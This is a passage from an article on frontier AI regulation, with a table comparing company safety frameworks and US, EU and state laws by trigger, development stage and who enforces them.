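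Rules that require companies to give notice, secure weights, report incidents and admit outside assessors avoid much of this trouble, because they leave the decision to continue a project with the company and give no official a veto. Congress is considering similar rules, and Reuters reports that one proposed bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

### Rules by stage

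| Rule | Trigger | Training and testing | Internal use | Release | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Ability in tests | Security controls | Safeguards against the model's own actions (cybersecurity) | Safeguards against misuse | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability that OpenAI cannot rule out | Halt until safeguards meet the standard | Same | Safeguards against severe harm | OpenAI |
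| Anthropic, version 3 | Regular reports, and Anthropic's view of the risk | Delay in narrow circumstances | Risk report if the model adds significant risk | Risk report | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Early-warning tests, stronger security | Safety case for AI research abilities | Safety case | Google |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, for models on the EU market | Notification and weight security, with testing in dispute | In dispute | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | European Commission |
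| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Security of unreleased weights | Risk summaries sent to the state | Published safety information | California attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Published framework | Published framework | Published framework, incident reports | New York attorney general |
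| California's nuisance and unfair competition laws | Harm or risk to the public | Court orders and payments | Same | Same | Attorney general, through the courts |
| June 2026 executive order | Planned release | None | None | Government access for up to 30 days beforehand | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| Export controls | Commerce Department decision | Possible limits on foreign staff | Possible limits on foreign staff | Ban on foreign users | Commerce Department |
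| White House accord | Company's signature | Safety teams, outside auditors | Same | Same | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
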